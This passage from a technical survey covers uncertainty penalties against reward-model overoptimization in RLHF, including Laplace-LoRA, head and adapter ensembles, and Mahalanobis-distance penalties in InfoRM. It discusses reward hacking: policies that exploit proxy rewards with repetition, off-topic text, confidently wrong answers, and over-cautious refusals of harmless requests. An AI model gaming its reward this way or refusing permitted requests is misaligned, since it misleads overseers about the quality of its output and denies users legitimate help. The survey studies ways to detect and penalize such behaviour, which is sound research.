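In the example, the training responses (1,1) and (0,1) each have a score uncertainty of about 1, despite appearing 100 times. The uncertainty of their comparison is only 0.10. For (1,3) and (0,3), the score uncertainties rise to about 3, while the uncertainty of the comparison stays at 0.10.

Combining two score intervals can overstate the uncertainty in the gap between the scores. *RewardUQ* bounds the probability that one response beats another by combining the upper limit of one score with the lower limit of the other. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which uses uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses to label, does the same. With H and intervals that extend one u on each side of the score, this method would let the gap between (1,3) and (0,3) vary by 6 points either way, although the gap's standard deviation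 is 0.10.

The effect is large in real reward models too. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten last layers on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model and compared their scores on the RewardBench pairs. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20, and the table gives average variances across the ten layers.

| RewardBench category | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the difference within the pair |
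|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a score. For the reasoning pairs, this would be about 9, but the measured variance is only 1% of that. Almost all the disagreement on these pairs was an offset common to both responses. Part of the drop may come from pairs with nearly identical responses, since every last layer gives those similar scores. The order of the categories also changes, with chat having the lowest uncertainty when measured by scores and the highest when measured by differences.

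A common offset cancels if u is the same for all responses to a prompt, but because u involves a square root, the offset can also shrink real differences between responses. If the example had a third coordinate that was zero in all the training data, the embeddings (0,3,0) and (0,3,1) would have uncertainties of 3 and 3.16, so the penalty would be nearly the same for both. Subtracting (0,3,0) from both as a reference would change the uncertainties to 0 and 1.

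Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, include such a reference vector in their analysis. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves the ranking by r̂ unchanged but can greatly reduce the uncertainty. They suggest using the most common embedding in the data. However, a single vector for all prompts cannot remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt. Removing that offset requires a reference response to the same prompt.

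Zhu and colleagues also prove a sounder theorem than the one for M. They assume that the embeddings are fixed and the true reward is exactly linear in them, and they build their confidence region from differences between embeddings. In directions without data, the region relies on an assumed maximum length for the true weight vector. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of expected true reward for any number of comparisons n, while choosing the highest lower confidence bound loses an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. The multiplier on u in their proof grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, so the theorem supports the form of the penalty but gives no practical value for k.

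### When the embedding is wrong

All these formulas depend on the response only through its embedding, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score and the same u, whichever matrix the developer chooses. If the reward model's embedding captures format and confident tone but not arithmetic, the earlier answer that gave 17 × 24 as 418 has the same embedding as one that gives the correct 408. If the data contain enough comparisons of similar answers, u is small and the error goes unpenalized.

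Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding is more reliable than the last layer. The embedding comes from pretraining on a huge amount of text, whereas the last layer's weights depend entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer on a small, cleaner dataset made networks much less reliant on misleading features. They also cite work in which language models fine-tuned with noisy labels did well once the last layer was fitted to correct labels. These results show that embeddings often contain the information a better last layer would need. The results are weaker evidence about exploits, because optimization searches for responses on which the reward model is wrong, including any with poor embeddings.

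The theorem accounts for errors in the embedding with its additive constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant from u, reasoning that a term common to all responses does not affect how they compare. But the constant is only an upper limit on this error, which can be near zero for one response and close to the limit for another, and u leaves out that variation.

The quality of the embeddings matters. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a fixed embedding did much better when the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general language model.

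Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the linear function of the embedding with a more flexible one, a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from a new embedding's similarity to stored ones. They stored the embeddings of 2,000 random training examples. With the usual similarity function, exp(−‖e − e′‖²/2l²), where l is a length scale, uncertainty rises with distance from the stored examples and then levels off. The linear formulas have no such ceiling, since doubling an embedding doubles both r̂ and u. The Gaussian process still has the problem of counting single responses rather than comparisons, and it cannot distinguish responses that have the same embedding.

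### Ensembles of small heads

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several versions of the last layer, called heads. Each head takes the same embedding and produces its own score, and the standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate u. The rest of the model runs once per response, however many heads there are.

Banerjee and colleagues first trained their whole model with a single head, then froze everything below it, added nine more heads and trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 weights in total. The model takes 9.3 gigabytes, while ten separate copies would take about 90. Training the heads took 7 hours on four GPUs, compared with 51 hours for the original model. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the sevenfold difference to freezing, but the heads also trained for half as many steps, so each step was less than four times as fast.

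A linear head has no hidden layers, and its loss has no separate minima for different heads to reach. Heads trained for long enough on the same labels agree on every weight the data determine. They differ only in the weights the data don't determine, because training never moves those from their random starting values. In the two-coordinate example, if each head's starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the heads' scores for (0,3) have a standard deviation of 3, as with H. An ensemble of linear heads is a random approximation to the Bayesian linear head, and with ten heads the standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. The ensemble also misses the uncertainty that label noise leaves in directions the data cover well, unless the heads train on different data.

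*RewardUQ* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* use small neural networks as heads. *RewardUQ* has 20 of them, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. On embeddings of length 4,096, they contain about 11 million weights in total, fewer than the entries of H⁻¹. Being nonlinear, they can agree on the training data and still diverge in many ways elsewhere. For head j, with weights θ_j and starting weights θ_j⁰, the loss is

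Bradley-Terry loss + a‖θ_j − θ_j⁰‖² + c·average of (r̂_j(x,y⁺) + r̂_j(x,y⁻))².

The term with coefficient a pulls each head towards its own random starting point. Without it, long training could make the heads more alike even where the data do not require it. The term with coefficient c, the centring term of Eisenstein and colleagues, stops the heads from drifting to different offsets, which would inflate u.

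As a side effect, centring can make the heads agree on a score that no label supports. It penalizes the sum of the two scores, which adds to the curvature of the loss exactly the (z⁺ + z⁻)(z⁺ + z⁻)ᵀ terms that separate M from H. In the two-matrix example, the two embeddings add up to (1,2). If every linear head has learned a weight of 4 on the first coordinate, centring pushes the weight on the second towards −2, and all the heads then give (0,3) a score near −6. The pull towards random starting points works against this, so the ratio of a to c determines how much the heads still disagree.

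*RewardUQ* calls centring crucial, but the best settings in its own search omitted centring for three of the ten underlying models and the pull towards the starting point for two. The search judged settings on ordinary comparisons, where an offset common to both responses does not reduce accuracy. A penalty on single scores is more vulnerable to such an offset.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) make their heads differ by assigning each training example to one head at random. With five heads, each would learn from about a fifth of the data, so a rare kind of comparison may reach only some heads. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the main reward estimate is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. As with other variance outputs, a small standard deviation doesn't guarantee that the head was trained on relevant data.

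Small heads still depend on the embedding. If the frozen layers represent the answers 418 and 408 identically, each head gives both answers the same score, however many heads there are. Ensemble members can represent a response differently only if training changes the layers below the head.

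## Uncertainty from low-rank adapters

An uncertainty estimate that covers the layers below the reward model's head needs a distribution over their weights, but a 7-billion-parameter model has too many weights for this to be practical. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a few million extra weights, called an adapter, spread across those layers. Researchers have estimated uncertainty from these weights by approximating the distribution around one trained adapter, training several adapters and comparing their scores, or learning a distribution during training.

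### A small change to each layer

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W₀ to produce its output h. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

h = W₀a + BAa.

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning and a third of the GPU memory. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, which makes the adapted model as fast as the base model.

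### Laplace-LoRA

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, apply the Laplace approximation to all the adapter weights and call the method Laplace-LoRA. The developer trains the adapter as usual. The plausible adapter weights θ then get a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights θ̂, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

F is the Fisher information, a measure of the loss's curvature, and λ is the prior precision, as for the Bayesian linear head. For comparisons,

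F = Σ p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)(g⁺ − g⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training pairs, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two scores with respect to the adapter weights. This is the matrix H of the linear head with gradients in place of embeddings.

F would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights. A rank-8 adapter on the query, value and output matrices of LLaMA2-7B has only about 6 million weights, but F would still take 144 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the curvature that links different matrices, so each A and each B gets its own block, and replace each block with a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices.

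Take a matrix W with input a, and let δ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to W's output. The gradient for the entry W_ij is δ_i·a_j, so the curvature linking W_ij and W_kl is the average of δ_i·δ_k·a_j·a_l. The Kronecker-factored form replaces this with

(average of δ_i·δ_k) × (average of a_j·a_l),

as if the gradients and the inputs varied independently. The block for an 8 × 4,096 matrix A has about a billion entries, while its two factors are 8 × 8 and 4,096 × 4,096. The larger factor is still the size of W₀, so Yang and colleagues keep only its leading directions, about ten, and update them example by example without ever building the whole factor.

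This has a drawback that matters for exploits. With ten directions kept, the data can reduce the variance in at most 8 × 10 = 80 of the 32,768 directions in which A's weights can vary. The variance in all the other directions stays at 1/λ, no matter how many comparisons bear on them. For each matrix, the variance of a score is therefore the squared length of its gradient divided by λ, minus a reduction for the directions kept. A response can get a large u because its score is sensitive to the weights in general, even if the training data contain many similar responses.

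The factored form is also poorly suited to comparisons. The exact F contains cross terms between g⁺ and g⁻, which cancel whatever the two responses have in common. If the code averages over the responses one at a time, it drops the cross terms, and F is built from individual responses, like the matrix M of Zhang and colleagues.

To choose λ, Yang and colleagues maximize an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the prior allows:

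log P(labels) ≈ log P(labels | θ̂) + log P(θ̂) + ½ log det Σ + constant.

A very small λ spreads the prior over many weights that fit the data badly, and a very large one makes θ̂ itself improbable. The search for λ takes 100 gradient steps and needs no validation data. The choice of λ matters because it sets the scale of u where the data have no influence. The formulas also assume that θ̂ maximizes fit and prior combined, but Yang and colleagues trained their adapters without weight decay, which usually plays the role of the prior.

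### Gradients and linearization

The last step turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a score. Laplace-LoRA treats the score as a straight-line function of the weights near θ̂:

f(x,y; θ) ≈ r̂(x,y) + ∇fᵀ(θ − θ̂).

The score is then normal, with variance

Λ(x,y) = ∇fᵀΣ∇f,

and u is √Λ. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient ∇f is simply the embedding, so the linear head is a special case. The gradients for earlier layers depend on what those layers computed. If 17 × 24 = 418 and 17 × 24 = 408 end up with the same embedding but differ lower down, they can have different values of u. However, the wrong answer will not necessarily have the larger one.

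Linearization assumes that the score changes linearly with the weights across their plausible range. The response itself can be unusual, since the gradient is calculated at that response. Adapters can break the assumption because they multiply two uncertain matrices. Suppose A and B are single numbers with trained values of 0.1 and 0, each has a variance of 1, and the input is 1. The linearized output has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true standard deviation is about 1. Weights that receive no training signal resemble this example because B starts at zero. Even so, Yang and colleagues note that linearized predictions usually work better than predictions from weights sampled from the Gaussian. One reason is that F is the exact curvature of the linearized model's loss, so the two approximations are consistent with each other.

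Each response needs its own gradient, which takes a backward pass through the network. With W₀ frozen, a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring takes about twice the computation, still much less than a five-member ensemble. Training can average gradients over a batch, but here the code has to store each one separately, at 6 million numbers per response.

Yang and colleagues measured only 1–5% more memory use with Laplace-LoRA, but they measured it during fine-tuning and while building the factors. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured memory during prediction, on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA used far more memory than every other method tested, and its memory use grew fastest with model size. The test used multiple-choice questions, for which Laplace-LoRA needs a gradient for each possible answer.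 A reward model has one output, so its overhead should be smaller.

Covering the lower layers improved the estimates on small training sets of common-sense questions. LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on one set of two-option questions had an average log loss of 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. Applying the Laplace approximation to the output layer's adapter alone reduced this to 0.98, and applying it to every adapter reduced it to 0.60. But much of the gain came from lowering confidence on every question. In a second comparison, which used a validation set, dividing all the model's outputs by one tuned number gave 0.68, against 0.66 for the full method. Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change the ranking of responses, so improving log loss this way doesn't help an uncertainty penalty.

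### The best-of-n test

In their 2024 paper on reward models, Yang and colleagues tested whether a Laplace-LoRA penalty reduces overoptimization. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction-response pairs. It generated two responses to each prompt in AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with a rank-8 adapter. The policy then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 validation prompts.

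One such set of responses gives results for every n. Sort the N = 12,500 responses to a prompt by the score used for selection, lowest first. The response in place i is the best of n random draws if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 below it, which has probability

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the expected gold reward at n. At n = 12,500 all the weight falls on the top response, so the far end of each curve depends on just 1,000 responses, one per prompt.

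Without a penalty, the gold reward rose and then began to fall at large n. Yang and colleagues tried subtracting k√Λ (the standard-deviation penalty) and kΛ (the variance penalty), with k from 1 to 10, and report considerable gains in gold reward over the single unpenalized model. The two penalties did about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. In a further test with k up to 30, large values of k harmed the standard-deviation penalty much more than the variance penalty.

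They also combined the method with an ensemble of proxies that differed in their initial adapter weights and the order of the training data. The ensemble's average score did significantly better than a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. For m proxies, the variance in the penalty was

(1/m²) Σ Λᵢ(x,y).

The formula gives the variance of an average of m independent scores. For five proxies with the same Λ, it is a fifth of the variance for one. But if all five overrate a response for the same reason, averaging shrinks the penalty but not the error. The formula also leaves out how much the proxies' scores disagree.

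The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can help a small proxy under strong selection. It does not show whether the gradients were needed, because it did not compare Laplace-LoRA with an estimate from the last layer alone on the same proxies. All the responses also came from the original policy, which is unlikely to write anything like the "quality and quality" loop that reinforcement learning produced. The paper concludes that the method also achieves the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, but its penalized experiments all use best-of-n.

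### Ensembles of adapters

A developer can also train several adapters on one frozen base model, each with its own last layer, and use the standard deviation of their scores as u. The adapters take little memory, since one with 6 million weights adds only 12 megabytes at two bytes per weight. But computation grows with the number of adapters. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each adapter needs its own pass through the network.

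B is initialized to zero, so the ensemble members all start with the base model's embeddings. They then learn small changes from the same labels, and so they tend to agree. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that this lack of diversity was the cause. If the base model's embeddings misrepresent a kind of response that the comparisons barely cover, training does little to correct the error in any adapter, and all the members can make the same mistake.

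Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to the training loss to make the members differ. For each adapted layer, it stacks the members' A matrices on top of one another. Five members of rank 8 give a matrix with 40 rows. If the members are identical, the stack has rank 8, and if all the rows are independent, it has rank 40. Gradient descent cannot maximize rank directly, so the term uses a smooth substitute:

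‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F.

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the stack's singular values, which measure its size along its main directions. The denominator, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by it ensures that scaling up the weights doesn't raise the ratio. The ratio is at most √8 (about 2.8) when the members are identical, and √40 (about 6.3) when the stack has 40 equally strong, independent directions.

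A high ratio does not guarantee that the scores differ. In 4,096 dimensions, 40 random rows are almost at right angles, so the ratio starts within about 1% of its maximum, when B is still zero and the adapters have no effect. The term can stop the A matrices from becoming alike during training, but it does not reward differences between the scores.

Another problem is that Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the ensemble's average score, so the labels constrain only the average. Linear heads on a shared embedding would all receive the same gradient under this loss, so the differences between them would stay at their random starting values. Their disagreement would be the same however much data they were trained on. This does not hold exactly for adapters, which are not linear, but the loss still does little to make members agree where data are plentiful.

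Accuracy gains on ordinary comparisons were small. With a 330-million-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 69.4% for one fully fine-tuned model and 69.7% for five adapters, with or without the diversity term. With Llama2-7B, trained on comparisons of how helpful responses were, accuracy was 68.5% for the single model, 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 72.0% with the diversity term. The reported calibration errors, between 0.48 and 0.52, are hard to interpret, because a model that was always certain and right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.30.

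Policy training provides stronger support for the diversity term. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range. However, Zhai and colleagues trained a separate policy against each ensemble, so the two sets of responses were different, and part of the contrast may come from the policies.

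Ordinary adapter ensembles may also be better than this suggests. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that adapter ensembles helped about as much as full ensembles in best-of-n, while ensembles of last layers helped little. *RewardUQ* found that adapter ensembles outperformed methods with frozen embeddings when the base was a general language model, although limited compute restricted that test to models of up to 4 billion parameters. It kept the adapters different from one another by pulling each towards its own random starting weights, as it did with small heads.

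*POETS* (2026) tested two other ways of making adapters differ, in ensembles of policies rather than reward models. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 increased the disagreement between members. So did weighting the training examples randomly for each member, with weights drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member then gives zero weight to about 37% of the examples and counts some of the others several times. This random weighting is more clearly connected to epistemic uncertainty than a term on the A matrices, because members disagree most where the answer depends on a few examples.

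### Variational adapters

Variational methods learn a distribution over adapter weights during training. In *BLoB* (2024), every entry of A has its own mean and variance, while B stays an ordinary matrix. Training maximizes

E[log P(labels | A, B)] − KL(q(A) ‖ prior),

where q is the learned distribution and the average is over samples of A drawn from it. The first term narrows q for weights that affect how well the model fits the labels. The second pulls q towards a wide prior, and it decides the width for weights that the labels do not constrain. To estimate uncertainty, the developer draws several adapters from q and runs the whole model with each.

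Later methods differ mainly in which parts they make random, as *BaRA* (2026) points out. ScalaBL (2025) writes the weight change as BEA and puts the distribution only on E, which has one scaling number per rank, so a rank-8 adapter has eight uncertain numbers. This takes very little compute, but A and B are fixed. If an unusual response differs from familiar ones only in directions that A maps to zero, the adapter in that layer adds no uncertainty for the difference. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead makes both A and B random.

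*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of random noise in its weights that keeps performance on a set of familiar examples within a tolerance. *BaLoRA* (2026) and *C-LoRA* (2025) make the adapter's uncertainty depend on the input. In *BaLoRA*, a small trained network sets the noise for each input, which has the same difficulty as a variance output on text unlike the training data.

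Samplawski and colleagues compared several of these methods on text and image questions. They judged BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method the most promising, often better than an ensemble of ten adapters and quicker to train, though each still ran the full model ten times per prediction. On one dataset, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared as the training set grew. The methods may therefore add little on familiar responses when the preference dataset has tens of thousands of comparisons. On medical images with heavy added noise, the Bayesian methods were much less certain of their wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning. This is closer to what an uncertainty penalty needs, but rescaling all the outputs by one number did about as well.

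Researchers have tried two adapter methods on reward models, Laplace-LoRA and adapter ensembles. The survey of earlier work in *RewardUQ* lists both but none of the variational adapters. Its only example of Laplace-LoRA is the work of Yang and colleagues.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do train a reward model variationally, but their distribution is over the preference probability and not over weights. The model reads N example comparisons in its prompt and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another. A number τ sets how narrow the distribution is. They prove that, for a single label and a uniform prior, the loss is lowest at

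τ = 2 + N/c,

where c is a fixed setting. With c = 1 and 16 examples, the best τ is 18 for every pair, whether the training data held thousands of similar responses or none.

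## Distance from familiar responses as a warning signal

Distance scores measure how far a response's embedding lies from the embeddings of familiar responses. They require little computation, no labels, and no distribution over the reward model's weights. But they measure how unusual a response is, whereas an uncertainty penalty should depend on how wrong the response's proxy reward may be.

### Unusual responses and misjudged ones

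A response that repeats the word "banana" 300 times is unlike anything in a preference dataset, but it is easy to judge, and a reward model may well give it the low score it deserves. Penalizing its novelty does no harm, because it would have scored low anyway. The penalty does harm when it lowers the score of a correct proof written as a sonnet, if the reward model had scored the proof correctly. It can also miss an answer that wrongly gives 17 × 24 as 418 in a familiar format, which the reward model may overrate.

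*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared scores based on a network's internal features with scores based on its confidence in its prediction. On medical images, the feature scores were better at identifying unfamiliar images but worse at identifying wrong predictions. A penalty against exploits needs to identify wrong predictions, so detecting novelty helps only to the extent that exploits are unusual.

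### Cosine and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest reference point is the centroid μ, the average embedding of a set of familiar responses. The cosine distance from μ to an embedding e is

1 − eᵀμ / (‖e‖‖μ‖),

which is 0 if e points in the same direction as μ and 1 if the two are at right angles. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses this distance with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, as the familiar set. It averages only about √N of the N training examples to get the centroid, which would be 245 out of 60,000.

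Cosine distance does not depend on the length of e, and it treats all directions alike. Familiar embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

D = √((e − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(e − μ)),

where C is the covariance matrix of the familiar embeddings. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 on one coordinate and 0.1 on another, with no correlation. Moving one unit away from the mean gives D = 0.1 along the first coordinate and D = 10 along the second.

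Both distances are measured from a single centroid. If the familiar set is half code and half poetry, the centroid lies between the two, where there may be no familiar responses. A strange response there still gets a small distance.

The Mahalanobis distance is closely related to the Bayesian width. If N familiar responses have an average embedding of zero and λ is small, the matrix M of Zhang and colleagues is roughly N·C, so √(eᵀM⁻¹e) is roughly D/√N. The two then rank responses identically. But the width shrinks as the data grow, while D is the same for a thousand familiar responses as for a million whose embeddings have the same spread.

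In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that D also matches the width for comparisons. They assume that the reward is linear in the embedding and that the two responses in each training pair are independent draws from the reference policy. The difference between two such draws has covariance 2C, so the matrix H for n pairs, with every weight set to 1, is roughly 2n·C.

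The independence assumption is wrong because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Suppose one coordinate represents the subject and has a variance of 9 across prompts but 0.01 among responses to one prompt. A response three units from the mean has an unremarkable D of about 1. But the two responses in a training pair typically differ by about 0.14 on this coordinate, so the labels contain almost no information about its weight. D therefore has the same flaw as M, because it counts single responses instead of comparisons.

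### Which responses count as familiar

If the familiar set is the reward model's training data, as in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a large distance at least indicates that the reward model was trained on few similar responses. Miao and colleagues instead use responses from the reference policy. The two sets are nearly the same when the reference policy wrote the responses that annotators compared, but in their experiments it did not. They fine-tuned their reference policies on ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained their reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF, which contains responses from Anthropic's models. If such a policy often writes code but the comparisons include little of it, code gets a small distance even though the reward model's scores for it are unreliable.

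A penalty on distance from the reference policy resembles the KL penalty. The two are almost the same when the embeddings of the trained and reference policies' responses are normally distributed with the same covariance, because the KL divergence between the two distributions is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. But the ordinary KL penalty compares probabilities of text, so it also penalizes a policy for putting the same content into different words. A distance penalty allows rewording as long as the embedding stays the same, and whether that is safe depends on what the embedding leaves out.

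### InfoRM's compressed embedding

Miao and colleagues compute their distance inside InfoRM, a reward model that an earlier version of their work introduced in 2024. InfoRM adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much the embedding can reveal about the text. If X is the text, S the embedding and Y the preference label, training aims to maximize

I(S; Y) − η·I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards embeddings that predict the label. The second penalizes anything else they reveal about the text, with a weight η.

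Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so training uses bounds on them. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. The embedding is a random draw from these normal distributions, and a small network converts it to a score. The loss for each pair is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus η times the KL divergence of each response's distribution from a standard normal. For one coordinate, this divergence is

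½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

The KL term for a coordinate is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, which makes the coordinate pure noise. To carry information, the coordinate needs a nonzero m or a smaller s, and either increases the KL term. A coordinate with m = 2 and s = 0.1 has a KL term of 3.8 nats, which adds 0.38 to the loss after multiplying by η = 0.1, the best value in the paper's tests. Giving both responses the same score produces a prediction loss of 0.69, so a coordinate this precise has to improve the predictions considerably to be worth keeping.

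The aim is to remove features the reward model should not rely on, such as length. The objective does not guarantee this. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, length predicts the label and so counts as relevant. In practice, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM was also more accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. With Llama2-7B, its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.7%, compared with 64.9% for the standard model, while the two were about equal on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons.

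### Exploits as outliers

To find out where exploits lie in this space, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify them. They gave it each response from the trained policies, along with the prompt, and counted the response as hacked if GPT-4 judged that it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

Responses labelled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others, whose distances looked similar to those of the reference policy's responses. This held for four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 15 datasets, which is wide coverage for this field. But the labels are narrower than the definition of an exploit. The labelling criteria don't include the proxy reward, and a fluent answer with a wrong fact meets none of them. Repetitive and off-topic text is also the kind most likely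 to look unusual. The result is therefore good evidence that the distance rises on conspicuous failures, but little evidence that it rises on errors in ordinary-looking answers.

The choice of distance made a big difference. In a comparison on Llama2-7B, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for all responses. Cosine distances are this small when the average embedding is long compared with the spread around it, because every embedding then points in nearly the same direction.

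In a standard reward model's embeddings, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and Miao and colleagues conclude that their distance measure works only in InfoRM's embedding space. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, which can distort distances, so the test is worth repeating with D itself. If they are right, developers cannot simply add this penalty to a standard reward model they already have.

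They also turned the distance into a measure of how far overoptimization has gone. If the reference policy's embeddings are normally distributed in 128 dimensions, D² has a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 128, and exceeds 168 for only 1% of responses. A typical familiar response is therefore about 11.3 from the centre, and the alarm threshold is about 13. The share of a policy's responses beyond the threshold stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better policies than a KL penalty on the standard reward model. (To make the normal assumption more accurate, they first discarded reference responses far from the centre. This also shrinks C and makes every other response look more distant.)

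### The penalty on Mahalanobis distance

The resulting penalty, which Miao and colleagues call IBL, has the usual form r̂ − k·D, and k = 0.1 worked best. It takes little computation because C⁻¹ for 128 coordinates has only 16,384 entries.

When neither used a penalty, InfoRM beat the standard reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama2-7B policies, and InfoRM's won 58.5% and lost 13.9% of comparisons on prompts from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. On the harmlessness half, it won 63.6% and lost 7.6%, but its performance there still declined late in training. The table shows how often a policy trained on InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost against two alternatives also trained on InfoRM, with ties making up the rest.

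| Policy model | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28% won, 24% lost | 39% won, 16% lost | 57% won, 13% lost | 30% won, 24% lost |
| Mistral-7B | 32% won, 19% lost | 42% won, 20% lost | 51% won, 16% lost | 33% won, 27% lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% won, 28% lost | 35% won, 20% lost | 51% won, 17% lost | 32% won, 28% lost |
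| Llama3-8B | 26% won, 21% lost | 44% won, 18% lost | 62% won, 17% lost | 32% won, 26% lost |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where exploitation remained, but it beat the KL penalty there by only four to six points. Its large advantage over KL came on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM without a penalty showed no clear exploitation and the KL penalty mostly held the policy back. This pattern fits the idea that a distance penalty restricts the policy less where no restriction is needed. When Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which reduces the risk of exploitation, the distance penalty's gain over no penalty on harmlessness prompts fell from 23 points to 9.

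GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and labelled the hacked responses, so any faults it overlooks are missing from both results. Neither the Bayesian width nor an ensemble of heads was tested on InfoRM, so it is unclear whether D is the best penalty for this embedding.

### Prediction error as a novelty score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure novelty by how badly a second network predicts a response's features, which requires no centroid or covariance matrix. An exploration technique in reinforcement learning gives an agent a bonus for reaching states where this prediction error is high. They subtract the error instead, and call the method caution.

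Let T(x,y) be the hidden state at the tenth layer of the frozen reward model for prompt x and response y. A second network P takes the same input and is trained to reproduce T by minimizing the average of ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖² over familiar responses. The uncertainty estimate u for a new response is the same squared error. This error tends to be larger on text unlike the familiar responses, because training does not constrain P on such text. Scoring a response takes one extra pass through P, which needs about as much compute as the reward model's own pass. Training P requires no preference labels.

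In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The familiar set was Llama's own answers to training questions from GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The tests used other GSM8K questions, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question has a known answer, so the experiments don't need a learned gold reward model, which can share blind spots with the reward model being tested. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at n = 512.

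| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Proxy reward with novelty penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest novelty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

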